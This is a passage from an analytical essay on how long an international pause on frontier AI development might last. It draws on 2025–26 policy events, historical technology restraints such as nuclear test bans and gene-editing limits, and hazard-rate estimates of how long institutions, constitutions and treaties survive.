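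Their claim also depends on AI staying expensive, which their research ban is partly meant to ensure. If the ban kept costs high for a hundred years, enforcement could stay limited to chip factories and data centres, and Barnett's prediction would be wrong. If research continued despite the ban and costs fell, governments would have to choose between ending the pause and monitoring far more people. Barnett thinks a global police state would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but in 2023 he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.

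### Public support

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, along with strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent AI researchers, signed it, as did tens of thousands of others. The proposed prohibition has no end date, so it is a moratorium in the sense used here, and it could last for decades if scientists stayed divided.

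Polls suggest that many Americans support restrictions on AI development. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, cite the institute's finding that 64% of Americans want no superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe and controllable. In 2023, about 60% supported a six-month pause. In other polls that year, 61% said that AI poses risks to humanity, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned that it could cause human extinction.

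This is broad support for caution but weak evidence of support for a very long pause. Someone who wants superintelligence to be proved safe may expect the proof to take only five years. The questions did not mention higher prices, delayed medicines or foreign inspectors, and the answers cannot show what people in China think.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill that would ban superintelligence, pause the development of advanced AI and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked the prime minister to support a bill to ban superintelligence and to seek an international agreement (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The British government said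 it did not support the bill.

### What Anthropic asked for

Much of the discussion of a pause in 2026 followed Anthropic's report *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, which warns that AI systems might become able to design their own successors. Anthropic wants the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", though news coverage often described the report as a call for a pause. It promises to help build the verification systems that this option would need, and expects that it would slow down or pause if those systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

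Anthropic did not offer to stop alone. It said that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would achieve much less and mainly change who was in the lead. It also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but it left all three open. Anthropic used the word "temporarily", and nothing in the report supports a pause of decades.

The proposal got a cool reception. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), an analysis from Shanghai, notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public three days before the report and released new models five days after it. The analysis also reports a suspicion that a pause would protect Anthropic's position by keeping new competitors out. Because the offer depends on trust, this suspicion could make rivals less likely to accept it, even though such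 a motive would not make the proposal wrong.

### Where governments stand

No government has agreed to pause frontier AI, despite the statements, talks and proposals of 2025 and 2026. The United States and China have come closest to discussing the problem together. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

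Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported that they discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. The next day, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

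Unsurprisingly, they reached this understanding before any agreement to pause. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, the security researcher Muhammad Amir argues that a pause fails as soon as one side suspects the other of cheating, whereas some restraints benefit a country whatever its rival does. His examples are human control over lethal force, since no army wants its own machines to start a war without permission, and emergency communication between major powers. Amir may be too optimistic about human control, because an army that removed people from its decisions could react faster, but he is right that it requires less trust than a pause.

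The Chinese and American governments describe the danger differently in public. In November an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this hints at a higher *C* in Beijing, though the essay does not commit the government to anything. Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same month he told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in superintelligence, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. However good the inspections are, a pause is unlikely to begin if one leader sees it as protection and the other sees it as a handicap.

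Britain is trying to get a wider group of countries to agree on principles. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign at a summit in November 2027. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), lists four aims:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
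- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Independent checks could give countries some practice in inspecting one another's AI developers, as they would need to do during a pause. But the compact does not limit AI capabilities, so a developer could meet all four aims and keep building stronger systems.

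## How long past restraints on technology have lasted

Nobody has paused frontier AI development, so evidence about how long a pause might last has to come from other technologies. Scientists and governments have held several back, for between seven months and more than two centuries. The table gives the lengths of these restraints as of December 2026.

| Case | Trigger | Legal form | Length | Who would gain by breaking it | What ended or sustained it |
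|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (joining DNA from different species) | Fear that altered bacteria might escape | Voluntary | 7 months, 1974–75 | Laboratories racing to publish | Ended when scientists agreed safety rules |
| Gain-of-function research (making viruses more dangerous in order to study them) | Laboratory accidents | Halt in US federal funding | 3 years, 2014–17 | Some virologists | Ended when officials began reviewing each project |
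| Nuclear tests above ground | Radioactive fallout | Treaty | 63 years | States developing new weapons | Underground tests were still legal |
| Human cloning | Dolly the sheep, 1997 | National laws | 29 years | A few clinics and would-be parents | Moral objections, danger, little demand |
| Heritable gene editing | New editing tools, then edited babies in 2018 | National laws and a US spending rule | About 11 years in the US | Startups and some families | The same, plus embryo screening |
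| Nuclear power, Germany | Fukushima accident, 2011 | Three-month halt, then a law | 15 years | Power companies | Public opposition, other energy sources |
| Nuclear power, US | Accident at Three Mile Island, 1979, and rising costs | Strict licensing, no ban | About 36 years | Power companies | High costs, cheap gas |
| Genetically modified (GM) crops, Europe | Food scares | Blocked approvals, then national bans | 28 years, in changing forms | Seed companies, some farmers | Consumer opposition, imports |
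| Firearms, Tokugawa Japan | End of the civil wars | Licences and control of gunmakers | About 250 years | Rebellious lords | Peace and isolation, until foreign warships came |

### Short halts and lasting bans

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett divides moratoriums into those that were soon lifted and those that became indefinite bans. He puts the halts of 1974 and 2014 in the first group, along with a partial halt on genetic screening that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) imposed in 2013. The second group includes the moratoriums on above-ground nuclear tests, human cloning and heritable gene editing.

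The 1974 halt began when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked the world's biologists to put off certain experiments. Berg had planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Biologists everywhere seem to have complied. In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume the experiments, with stricter containment for the more dangerous ones.

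In 2014 the US government stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the halt in 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing each proposal. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written new rules.

The objections behind a halt are more useful for predicting how it will turn out than Barnett's groups, which describe how past halts turned out. In 1974 and 2014 people mainly feared an accident, and researchers who wanted to resume work could offer precautions against it. Objections to heritable editing go beyond accidents. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports on a national dialogue in October, which concluded that reliable editing would still leave questions about unequal access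 and eugenics.

A convincing safety test could end an AI pause if people objected only to the danger, as the Asilomar conference ended the halt on recombinant DNA research, although Barnett doubts that any developer could pass such a test for decades. Passing the test would not be enough to end the pause if people came to think that building superintelligence was wrong in itself.

### Nuclear testing

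The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958, but the halt lasted less than three years. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and exploded the largest bomb in history the following month. More nuclear tests took place in 1962 than in any other year. Barnett describes the 1963 test ban as a 1958 moratorium that governments later wrote into law, which leaves out this return to testing. The moratorium's collapse is a worrying precedent for an AI pause that relies on goodwill.

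The 1963 treaty has lasted much longer, but it required less of its members than a complete ban would have. They could move their tests underground, where about three quarters of all nuclear tests have taken place. France and China never signed it and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers underground tests too. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that 179 countries have ratified it. It is still not in force, because nine countries that must ratify it first have not. The largest nuclear powers have nevertheless voluntarily halted testing since the 1990s.

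That halt is now in doubt. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that no state is openly violating the treaty, but that the United States has accused China and Russia of very small secret tests. Monitoring data on one alleged Chinese test in 2020 are inconclusive. Short-notice inspections might settle such disputes, but the treaty allows them only once it is in force. President Trump has threatened to resume US nuclear testing, which stopped in 1992. In September the US government set off an underground chemical explosion in Nevada to get better at detecting small nuclear ones, according to its nuclear security agency (NNSA, 2026).

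The United States has carried out more than half of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history, so it would gain little from more. According to Losey (2025), in *Experts*, specialists agreed that if it resumed testing, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The leader in AI might similarly welcome a pause that preserved its lead. But nuclear powers give up little by not testing, because they can maintain their weapons with simulations and old test data. An AI pause, by contrast, would stop the progress that countries are competing over.

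Other nuclear restraints are weaker still. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, expired in 2026. When the American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen that November, they promised only a dialogue on nuclear risks (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026).

### Cloning and gene-edited babies

After scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, many countries outlawed cloning babies. The United States never passed a federal ban. In 2002 a company linked to a religious sect claimed to have produced a cloned baby but offered no proof, and no case has been confirmed since.

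People have broken the restraint on heritable gene editing at least once. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* describes how leading scientists, including gene-editing pioneers Feng Zhang and Emmanuelle Charpentier, responded by calling for a moratorium. A Chinese court later sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison.

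No comprehensive global treaty governs genome editing. *Technology-responsive regulation for genome editing* explains that international rules consist mainly of statements and guidelines, which work only if countries adopt them. In the United States, the main barrier is a passage of about 100 words that Congress has added to federal spending bills every year for about a decade. It prevents the FDA from considering trials that involve edited embryos, according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026). Because Congress keeps renewing this one-year restriction without making it permanent, it may be the clearest example of the repeatedly extended halt that Barnett expects for AI.

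The restraint on heritable gene editing still held in late 2026. Wits University reports that no country has a law explicitly permitting it. But several companies have worked toward it. Two American startups that planned to create gene-edited babies have closed because of money problems and internal conflict, according to a WIRED report relayed by the Center for Genetics and Society. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that a co-founder of one of them now runs Origin Genomics, which wants to show that the benefits of embryo editing outweigh its risks. Another company, Preventive, has considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates.

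Most of the gene therapy industry is more cautious. In 2025 three of its organisations called for a ten-year global ban on heritable editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. Their members mostly work on treatments whose genetic changes patients do not pass on to their children, so they probably have more to lose from a scandal than to gain from edited babies. AI companies are in a different position because a pause would forbid their next products.

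### Ord's argument from moral norms

Toby Ord thinks changed moral attitudes, more than laboratory inspectors, have kept people from cloning or engineering humans. "We stopped wanting to do it," he told Wiblin. He argues similarly that men gave women the vote partly because they came to think it was right, though an economist who looked only at self-interest would not have expected them to share their power.

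Ord would like a norm of this kind against research that makes an AI system's reasoning impossible for people to follow. He wants researchers to feel that creating such a technology would be a terrible thing to do. This norm is more realistic than one against AI in general, because fairly few people could do the research and most of them know one another's work.

Cloning is good evidence for his view, especially in the United States, where people have refrained from it without a federal ban. But cloning is still dangerous. Chinese scientists who cloned monkeys in 2018 had to implant dozens of embryos to get two healthy infants. Gene editing has a similar problem, because nobody can check every cell of an edited embryo without destroying it. Some of what looks like moral restraint may be reluctance to use a method that doesn't yet work well.

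Few people need heritable editing, either. Most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can screen their embryos and choose one without it. Undark cites an estimate that couples for whom every embryo would inherit the disease account for fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. Parents who want a smarter child are a much larger potential market, but scientists don't know which genes to change.

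The moral objection is narrower than Ord suggests. In a 2020 survey of 20 countries, most respondents in every country approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease a baby would otherwise be born with. Much of the revulsion against eugenics came after forced sterilisation and the crimes of Nazi Germany, so a similarly strong norm against superintelligence might not develop until AI had done serious harm.

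Even a strong norm leaves a few people willing to break it. One known offender since 2015 is a good record for gene editing, where the harm was limited to a few children and their possible descendants, but it would not be good enough for a technology that could kill everyone the first time somebody succeeded in building it. Ord proposes combining norms with a verifiable agreement between the United States and China. Norms would make the agreement easier to enforce, because inspectors would have fewer people to watch and colleagues would be more willing to report violations.

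### Nuclear power and genetically modified crops

Germany is Barnett's example of a temporary halt that became permanent, but in 2002 it had already passed a law to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives in 2010, months before the Fukushima accident. The three-month halt of 2011 therefore returned Germany to a policy that many voters already supported. A country without that history might well have restarted its reactors.

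Once restored, Germany's nuclear phase-out held even when Russia cut gas supplies to Europe in 2022, just as the country was preparing to close its last three reactors. The government kept them open for only three and a half months past the deadline. Germany could do without the reactors because it had coal, wind and imported electricity.

The US Atomic Energy Commission projected in 1973 that nuclear plants would supply more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. In 2000 they supplied about a fifth. Regulation was one reason, but construction overruns, cheap gas and slow growth in demand also discouraged companies from building, so this is only partly a case of restraint.

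Ord thinks that a long moratorium on AI could get easier to maintain as people got used to it and investors turned to other things. American nuclear power partly supports this, since the industry lost suppliers and experienced workers, which made new plants even more expensive. However, after decades of inactivity, interest has revived now that companies need electricity for AI data centres. Some are trying to reopen closed reactors, and in 2025 Trump set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050.

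European shoppers turned against GM food in the 1990s, when mad cow disease and contaminated animal feed had damaged their trust in regulators. EU governments stopped approving new GM crops in 1998. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the delay had broken trade rules. By then approvals had resumed, but European farmers still grow only one GM crop, a type of maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 each EU country has been able to ban GM crops on its territory. In December 2025 EU negotiators agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the GM rules.

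Europeans have given up little by restricting GM crops, because they can import GM soya to feed their animals. Unlike a country pausing AI, they could also act alone, because GM maize grown in Iowa did not endanger them.

### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

The best-known restraint to last for centuries is Japan's supposed abandonment of the gun. Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese armies soon used them in large numbers. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, took control of gunmaking and required licences. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin presented this as a society choosing to return to the sword, and suggested that other countries could likewise turn away from nuclear weapons.

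Historians have since cast doubt on Perrin's account. David Howell showed in a 2009 article that guns remained common in the countryside, where farmers used them to protect crops from wild boar and deer. In some areas villagers seem to have owned more guns than the local lord's soldiers. Samurai seldom used firearms, mainly because Japan had hardly any wars for two centuries rather than because they had renounced them. Japan's guns changed little during this time, while European weapons improved.

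A better example from the same period is the ban on large ships, which the shogunate extended to all lords in 1635 to keep them from becoming too powerful. The ban lasted 218 years, and the shogunate lifted it within months of American warships arriving in 1853 to demand that Japan open its ports. This suggests that a government can restrain a technology for centuries if it controls everyone who might use it and faces no rival from outside. A worldwide AI pause would face no outside rival, but no single authority would control everyone who might develop AI unless governments created one.

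### How AI differs from these cases

People gave up fairly little under most of these restraints. Breaking one would have brought a scientific prize, cheaper electricity or a new business. Barnett thinks a country that broke an AI pause, by contrast, could become richer than the rest of the world combined. Many of the restrained technologies also had good substitutes, such as underground tests or embryo screening. People could use existing AI during a pause, but they would find it a less satisfying substitute if they believed stronger systems could cure their diseases.

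The record is worse where the military stakes were high. The 1963 treaty restricted nuclear tests but left countries free to enlarge their arsenals, which the superpowers did. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went much further and banned a whole class of weapons. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people and continued into the early 1990s. The convention had no inspectors, and Western governments began to understand the scale of the programme only after a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989.

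An AI pause would have some advantages that these restraints lacked. Fear of extinction is a stronger motive than dislike of GM food, provided governments feel it. AI also depends on advanced chips, which come from a few large factories, while biologists can edit an embryo in an ordinary laboratory. These advantages are greatest early on. If dangerous AI became cheap to build, it would be easier to hide than a biological weapons programme, and the temptation to build it would remain.

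### Forgotten failures

People who collect cases of restraint tend to choose ones that are famous because they worked, and to leave out failures, which are easier to forget. In 1139 a church council forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, but armies kept using them for centuries. At The Hague in 1899, governments agreed to a five-year ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Several major powers refused to renew the ban in 1907, and aircraft were bombing European cities by 1914.

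Some successful restraints are hard to find, because a technology stopped at an early stage may have been forgotten. Other apparent successes may not be restraints at all, since companies abandon many technologies because they are unprofitable. Nobody has a complete list, so the success rate among well-known cases is not a reliable guide to the chances of a new pause.

This matters more for a pause of centuries than for one of decades. Apart from Tokugawa Japan's, the only restraint in the table that has lasted more than fifty years is the 1963 test ban. Suppose that restraints are either all fragile, with a 50% chance of lasting fifty years, or all sturdy, with a 90% chance. If the yearly risk of collapse stays constant, a fragile restraint has a 1.6% chance of lasting three hundred years and a sturdy one has a 53% chance. Yet a given restraint is only 1.8 times as likely to last fifty years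 if restraints are sturdy than if they are fragile, so one that has lasted that long is weak evidence that they are sturdy.

Five such successes would favour the sturdy view by about 19 to 1. Adding one forgotten failure would reduce the ratio to less than 4 to 1, and adding a second would make the evidence slightly favour the fragile view.

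## How long institutions survive

The record of past restraints on technology is short and leaves out many failures. Researchers have much fuller records of the kinds of institution that would have to maintain a pause, including obscure ones that failed. These records give rough hazard rates, which can be used to estimate an institution's chance of lasting a decade, a century or longer.

### International organisations

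A worldwide pause would probably need an international body to inspect data centres and settle disputes. *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) covers 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005, each with at least three member states, a permanent office, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 (39%) had ended, at an average age of 23 years. That average leaves out the organisations that still exist, so it understates how long a typical one lasts.

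Member states replaced 61 of the 218 organizations with a successor, dissolved 58 and merged 40 into other bodies. Another 48 ended through inactivity, and only four ended because their founding treaties expired.

The risk varied greatly over time. In the 1940s, 29% of existing organisations ended, or about 3.4% a year. In the 1980s only 5% did, or about 0.5% a year. An organisation that faced each decade's average risk from the 1910s to the 2000s would have had a 16% chance of surviving all ten decades, equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.8% a year. If mergers and replacements don't count as endings, the rate is roughly half that.

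Survival also varies with the type of organisation. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's statistical model, security organisations, which include alliances and disarmament bodies, were about 1.8 times as likely as economic ones to end in a given year without a merger or successor. Technical and scientific organisations were about half as likely as economic ones. The International Telecommunication Union (1865) and the Universal Postal Union (1874) both survived two world wars, but no government expects a military advantage from leaving the postal union. An AI inspectorate would do technical work on a matter of national security, so the record of security organisations is probably the better guide.

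Dijkstra and Debre (2022) are more optimistic in *The Death of Major International Organizations*. They start from a count that mostly excludes mergers and replacements, in which 140 of 534 organisations (26%) have died. They class an organisation as major if it had at least half the world's states as members, strong powers such as a court, or at least 50 staff. Only 10% of major organisations had died, compared with 33% of minor ones, though a closer check raised the number of dead major organisations from 16 to 21. These died for very different reasons. The Warsaw Pact lost its purpose when Soviet power collapsed, the International Refugee Organization had done much of its work, and the staff of a body that managed the Kagera River had to flee the war in Rwanda.

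An AI inspectorate would count as a major organisation, which is encouraging. But organisations that survive have more time to gain members, so their size is partly a result of their survival.

Many survivors also do very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, classed about 52% of international economic organisations since 1950 as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as "zombies", which keep operating but make hardly any progress towards their goals. About two in five of the surviving organisations were therefore zombies, even though an organisation had only to meet at least once a year and make some progress to count as alive. A zombie inspectorate could be worse than none, because governments might rely on inspections that no longer found anything.

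### States

A pause would also depend on the states that agreed to it. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) examined 324 premodern states using survival analysis, a method medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. It found that the states' risk of ending rose steeply for about two centuries and then levelled off, which allowed a few to last far longer than the rest. In people, by contrast, the risk of dying doubles every six or seven years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

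Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that a second database, of 291 societies, gave similar results. But an earlier study by Samuel Arbesman found that an empire's age had no effect on its risk of ending. According to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*, Arbesman's 41 ancient empires lasted 220 years on average, and their lifespans fitted a constant hazard rate, which works out at about 0.45% a year. Scheffer and colleagues' sample is much larger, so their result is probably more reliable.

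Both studies depend on what counts as the end of a state. Luke Kemp, who built the main database for the 2023 study, warns that some entries end with a complete collapse and others only with a new dynasty or form of government. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024), he also describes the dates as rough, since many of these changes took decades.

A change of rulers could matter as much for a pause as a collapse would, because the new rulers might reject what the old ones had signed. They might also keep to it, as Russia did when it took over the Soviet Union's nuclear treaties after the 1991 breakup. In 2026 the United States is 250 years old and the People's Republic of China is 77, so if modern states age as premodern ones did, China's risk would keep rising throughout a century-long pause.

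### Constitutions

A government could try to bind its successors by writing a pause into its constitution, but constitutions usually end sooner than states do. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) collected 792 national constitutions adopted since 1789, of which 192 were still in force. Using survival analysis, which accounts for constitutions that have not yet ended, they estimate that half end by age 18 and only 19% reach 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years.

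The average lifespan of a constitution varies by region, from about 10 years in Africa to 32 in Western Europe. It fell from 21 years up to the First World War to 12 years after it. Only 14 of about 900 constitutions had reached the age of 100 by 2014, according to The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014). Many of the others were too recent to have reached that age.

The risk that a constitution will end seems to fall eventually. An extract from the book in I-CONnect's *Are Constitutions like Marriage?* (2009) puts the peak at age 15, when about 27 in every 1,000 constitutions end that year, and the risk at age 50 at about 20 in 1,000. The pattern may be right, but the figures are too low to fit the age by which the book says half of constitutions have ended. Even if the risk stayed at its peak every year, half would still be in force after 25 years.

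Elkins and colleagues trace most replacements to leaders who find the constitution in their way, often during a crisis. In 1937 Brazil's president, Getúlio Vargas, voided a three-year-old constitution that barred his re-election. In their model, a coup roughly doubles the risk that a constitution ends, and defeat in war raises it by about half. A leader who believed superintelligence could win a war would have a similar motive to remove a constitutional ban on it.

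A new constitution often keeps parts of the old one, so the ban might carry over. But each replacement would give the ban's opponents a chance to drop it.

### Arms control treaties

Treaties that limit weapons are the closest legal model for a pause. Several of the best known have ended or lost members:

| Treaty | In force from | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (battleships) | 1923 | Japan gave notice, and the treaty expired in 1936 |
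| Non-Proliferation Treaty (spread of nuclear weapons) | 1970 | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003; the treaty continues |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 1972 | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | 1988 | The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe | 1992 | Russia left in 2023, and NATO members suspended it |
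| Mine Ban Treaty | 1999 | Five countries that border Russia left in 2025–26; the treaty continues |
| Open Skies (observation flights) | 2002 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021; the treaty continues |
| New START (long-range nuclear weapons) | 2011 | Expired in 2026 |

This is a list of prominent cases, so it can't give a yearly rate. It does suggest that treaties with many members often survive the loss of a few, while a treaty between two rivals ends when either leaves. An AI pause treaty might have 150 members and still depend on the United States and China. If either left, the treaty could remain in force among the others, but the pause would be over.

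### From a yearly risk to a century

If an institution's hazard rate *h* stays constant, its chance of surviving for *T* years is

(1 − *h*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

For an even chance of survival, *h* has to be about 0.69 divided by *T*. The required rate falls in proportion to the length of the pause:

| Length of pause | Highest yearly risk for a 50% chance | Highest yearly risk for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
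| 10 years | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 50 years | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 100 years | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 300 years | 0.2% | 0.04% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| 1 million years | 7 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

The historical rates can go into the same formula. These are new calculations, and they assume that each rate stays constant:

| Institution | Yearly risk | Chance of 10 years | Chance of 100 years | Chance of 300 years |
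|---|---|---|---|---|
| National constitutions | 3.8% | 68% | 2% | 1 in 100,000 |
| International organisations, at the rate of the 1940s | 3.4% | 71% | 3% | 1 in 30,000 |
| International organisations, 1910s to 2000s | 1.8% | 83% | 16% | 0.4% |
| The same, without mergers and replacements | 0.9% | 91% | 40% | 7% |
| Arbesman's ancient empires | 0.45% | 96% | 63% | 26% |

All of these institutions could plausibly last through a ten-year pause. Only the ancient empires have a better than even chance of lasting a century, and none has a good chance of lasting the "few centuries" that Geoffrey Miller suggested. The 40% in the fourth row is too high as an estimate of working organisations, because it includes zombies, which still exist but don't really work. If two in five of the survivors were zombies, the chance of having a working organisation after a hundred years would be about 23%.

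The historical record could not show that an institution would last a million years. To be 95% confident that a type of institution had a yearly risk of failure as low as 7 in 10 million, researchers would have to observe about 4.3 million years of institutional life without a failure, such as a thousand institutions lasting 4,300 years each. The earliest states in Kemp's database began only about 5,100 years ago, and nearly all of the early ones have ended.

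### When several institutions must survive

A pause could depend on an American commitment, a Chinese one, an inspectorate, controls on chip factories and a court to settle disputes. If the pause fails when any one of them fails, and their failures are independent, their chances of survival multiply:

| Institutions that must all survive a century | If each has a 50% chance | If each has a 90% chance | Yearly risk allowed for each, for an even chance overall |
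|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 0.69% |
| 2 | 25% | 81% | 0.35% |
| 5 | 3% | 59% | 0.14% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 0.07% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 12% | 0.03% |

With five institutions, each has to be about five times as safe as a single one would need to be.

In practice, the institutions' failures would not be independent. The endings in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data cluster around wars and political upheavals. Among European organisations, 78% ended in the 1930s and 67% in the 1940s. The end of the Cold War helped to bring the worldwide figure back up to 18% in the 1990s, after the relatively safe 1980s.

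Multiplying the institutions' separate odds of survival gives too pessimistic a result when they share causes of failure. Suppose each of the five institutions has a yearly risk of 0.69%, of which 0.5 percentage points come from a major war that would destroy them all. The chance that all five survive a century is then 23%, compared with 3% if their risks were independent. But the war would also destroy any backup institutions, at the moment when governments had the strongest military reasons to build more powerful AI.

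### How the risk changes with age

Institutions of the same type can have very different hazard rates (yearly risks of ending), so an average can be misleading. If half of a group had a hazard rate of 5% and the other half 0.1%, the average in the first year would be 2.55%. At a constant 2.55%, about 8% would survive a century. In this group about 46% would, nearly all of them from the safer half. The group's hazard rate would fall as the fragile institutions disappeared, even if no single institution became safer.

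In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, international organisations are most likely to close in their first three decades, and the risk levels off at about age fifty. Of 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still operating in 2015, which implies an average risk of closure of no more than 0.7% a year. Most of the long-term survivors dealt with technical matters such as post, telegraphs, and weights and measures. A new AI inspectorate would not necessarily last as long, although each decade it survived would be a reason for more confidence.

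Premodern states had the opposite pattern, with their risk of ending rising for two centuries. If a pause's risk rose in the same way, its early success would make it look more durable than it was. Suppose the yearly risk rose steadily from 0.1% to 0.7% over two hundred years and then stayed there. Projecting the average risk from the first fifty years forward would give a 59% chance of lasting three centuries, but the true chance would be 22%.

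Researchers disagree in a similar way about businesses. *The mortality of companies* reviews two theories about older firms. One is that they accumulate rules that make them slow to adapt, and the other is that they become so specialised that new kinds of shock can ruin them. Other researchers have found that a constant risk of dying, whatever the firm's age, fits most firms well. Both theories about older firms could apply to an inspectorate that spent eighty years refining its methods for monitoring data centres and then had to deal with AI that did not need data centres.

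### Lapses and restorations

The survival formula treats the first failure as final, but states sometimes restore an agreement after it lapses. START I, a treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in December 2009. Its replacement, New START, did not come into force until February 2011. Inspections stopped for 14 months, but neither country used the gap to build up its forces.

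An AI pause could survive a lapse only if governments restored it within the breakout time, which is how long it would take to build dangerous AI after the pause lapsed. Suppose a pause has a 2% chance of lapsing each year, and governments take a year on average to restore it, with the same chance of success each month. If breakout takes three years, governments would restore the pause in time after 95% of lapses, and the chance of getting through a century without dangerous AI would be about 90%. If breakout takes six months, those figures fall to 39% and about 30%. If governments could never restore a lapsed pause, the chance of getting through the century would be 13%.

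The 90% figure is too optimistic for a long pause. Developers could make progress during each lapse, and governments could not erase what they had learned, so the next breakout would be quicker unless the restored limits were stricter. Some lapses also last far longer than a year. Gray describes a Central American organisation that folded in 1973, after a war between two of its members, and did not re-emerge until 1993.

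### Changes of purpose

An institution can also outlive its original purpose. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975 to promote economic integration, had little success with trade but turned to peacekeeping in 1990 and became good at it. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that even a stagnant organisation can be worth keeping, because regular meetings preserve its legal authority and its members' habit of working together until political conditions improve. This flexibility is also a danger for a pause, because an authority that spent decades granting exceptions for medicine and science might gradually become the body that licenses frontier AI.

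Control of an institution can change hands too. The European Commission of the Danube, founded in 1856, ran its own ships, police and courts. It survived the First World War, but Russia, Germany, Austria and Turkey lost their seats afterwards. A river commission could keep working without the defeated powers, whereas an AI inspectorate that expelled them could no longer inspect the countries with the most reason to cheat.

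A purpose can also outlive the institution that served it. The United Nations took over several functions of the League of Nations, and the UN's refugee agency continued much of the work of the International Refugee Organization. Responsibility for a pause could similarly move from one inspectorate to another, but security organisations are a poor precedent because states have usually let them end without a successor.

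## Designing institutions to last for centuries

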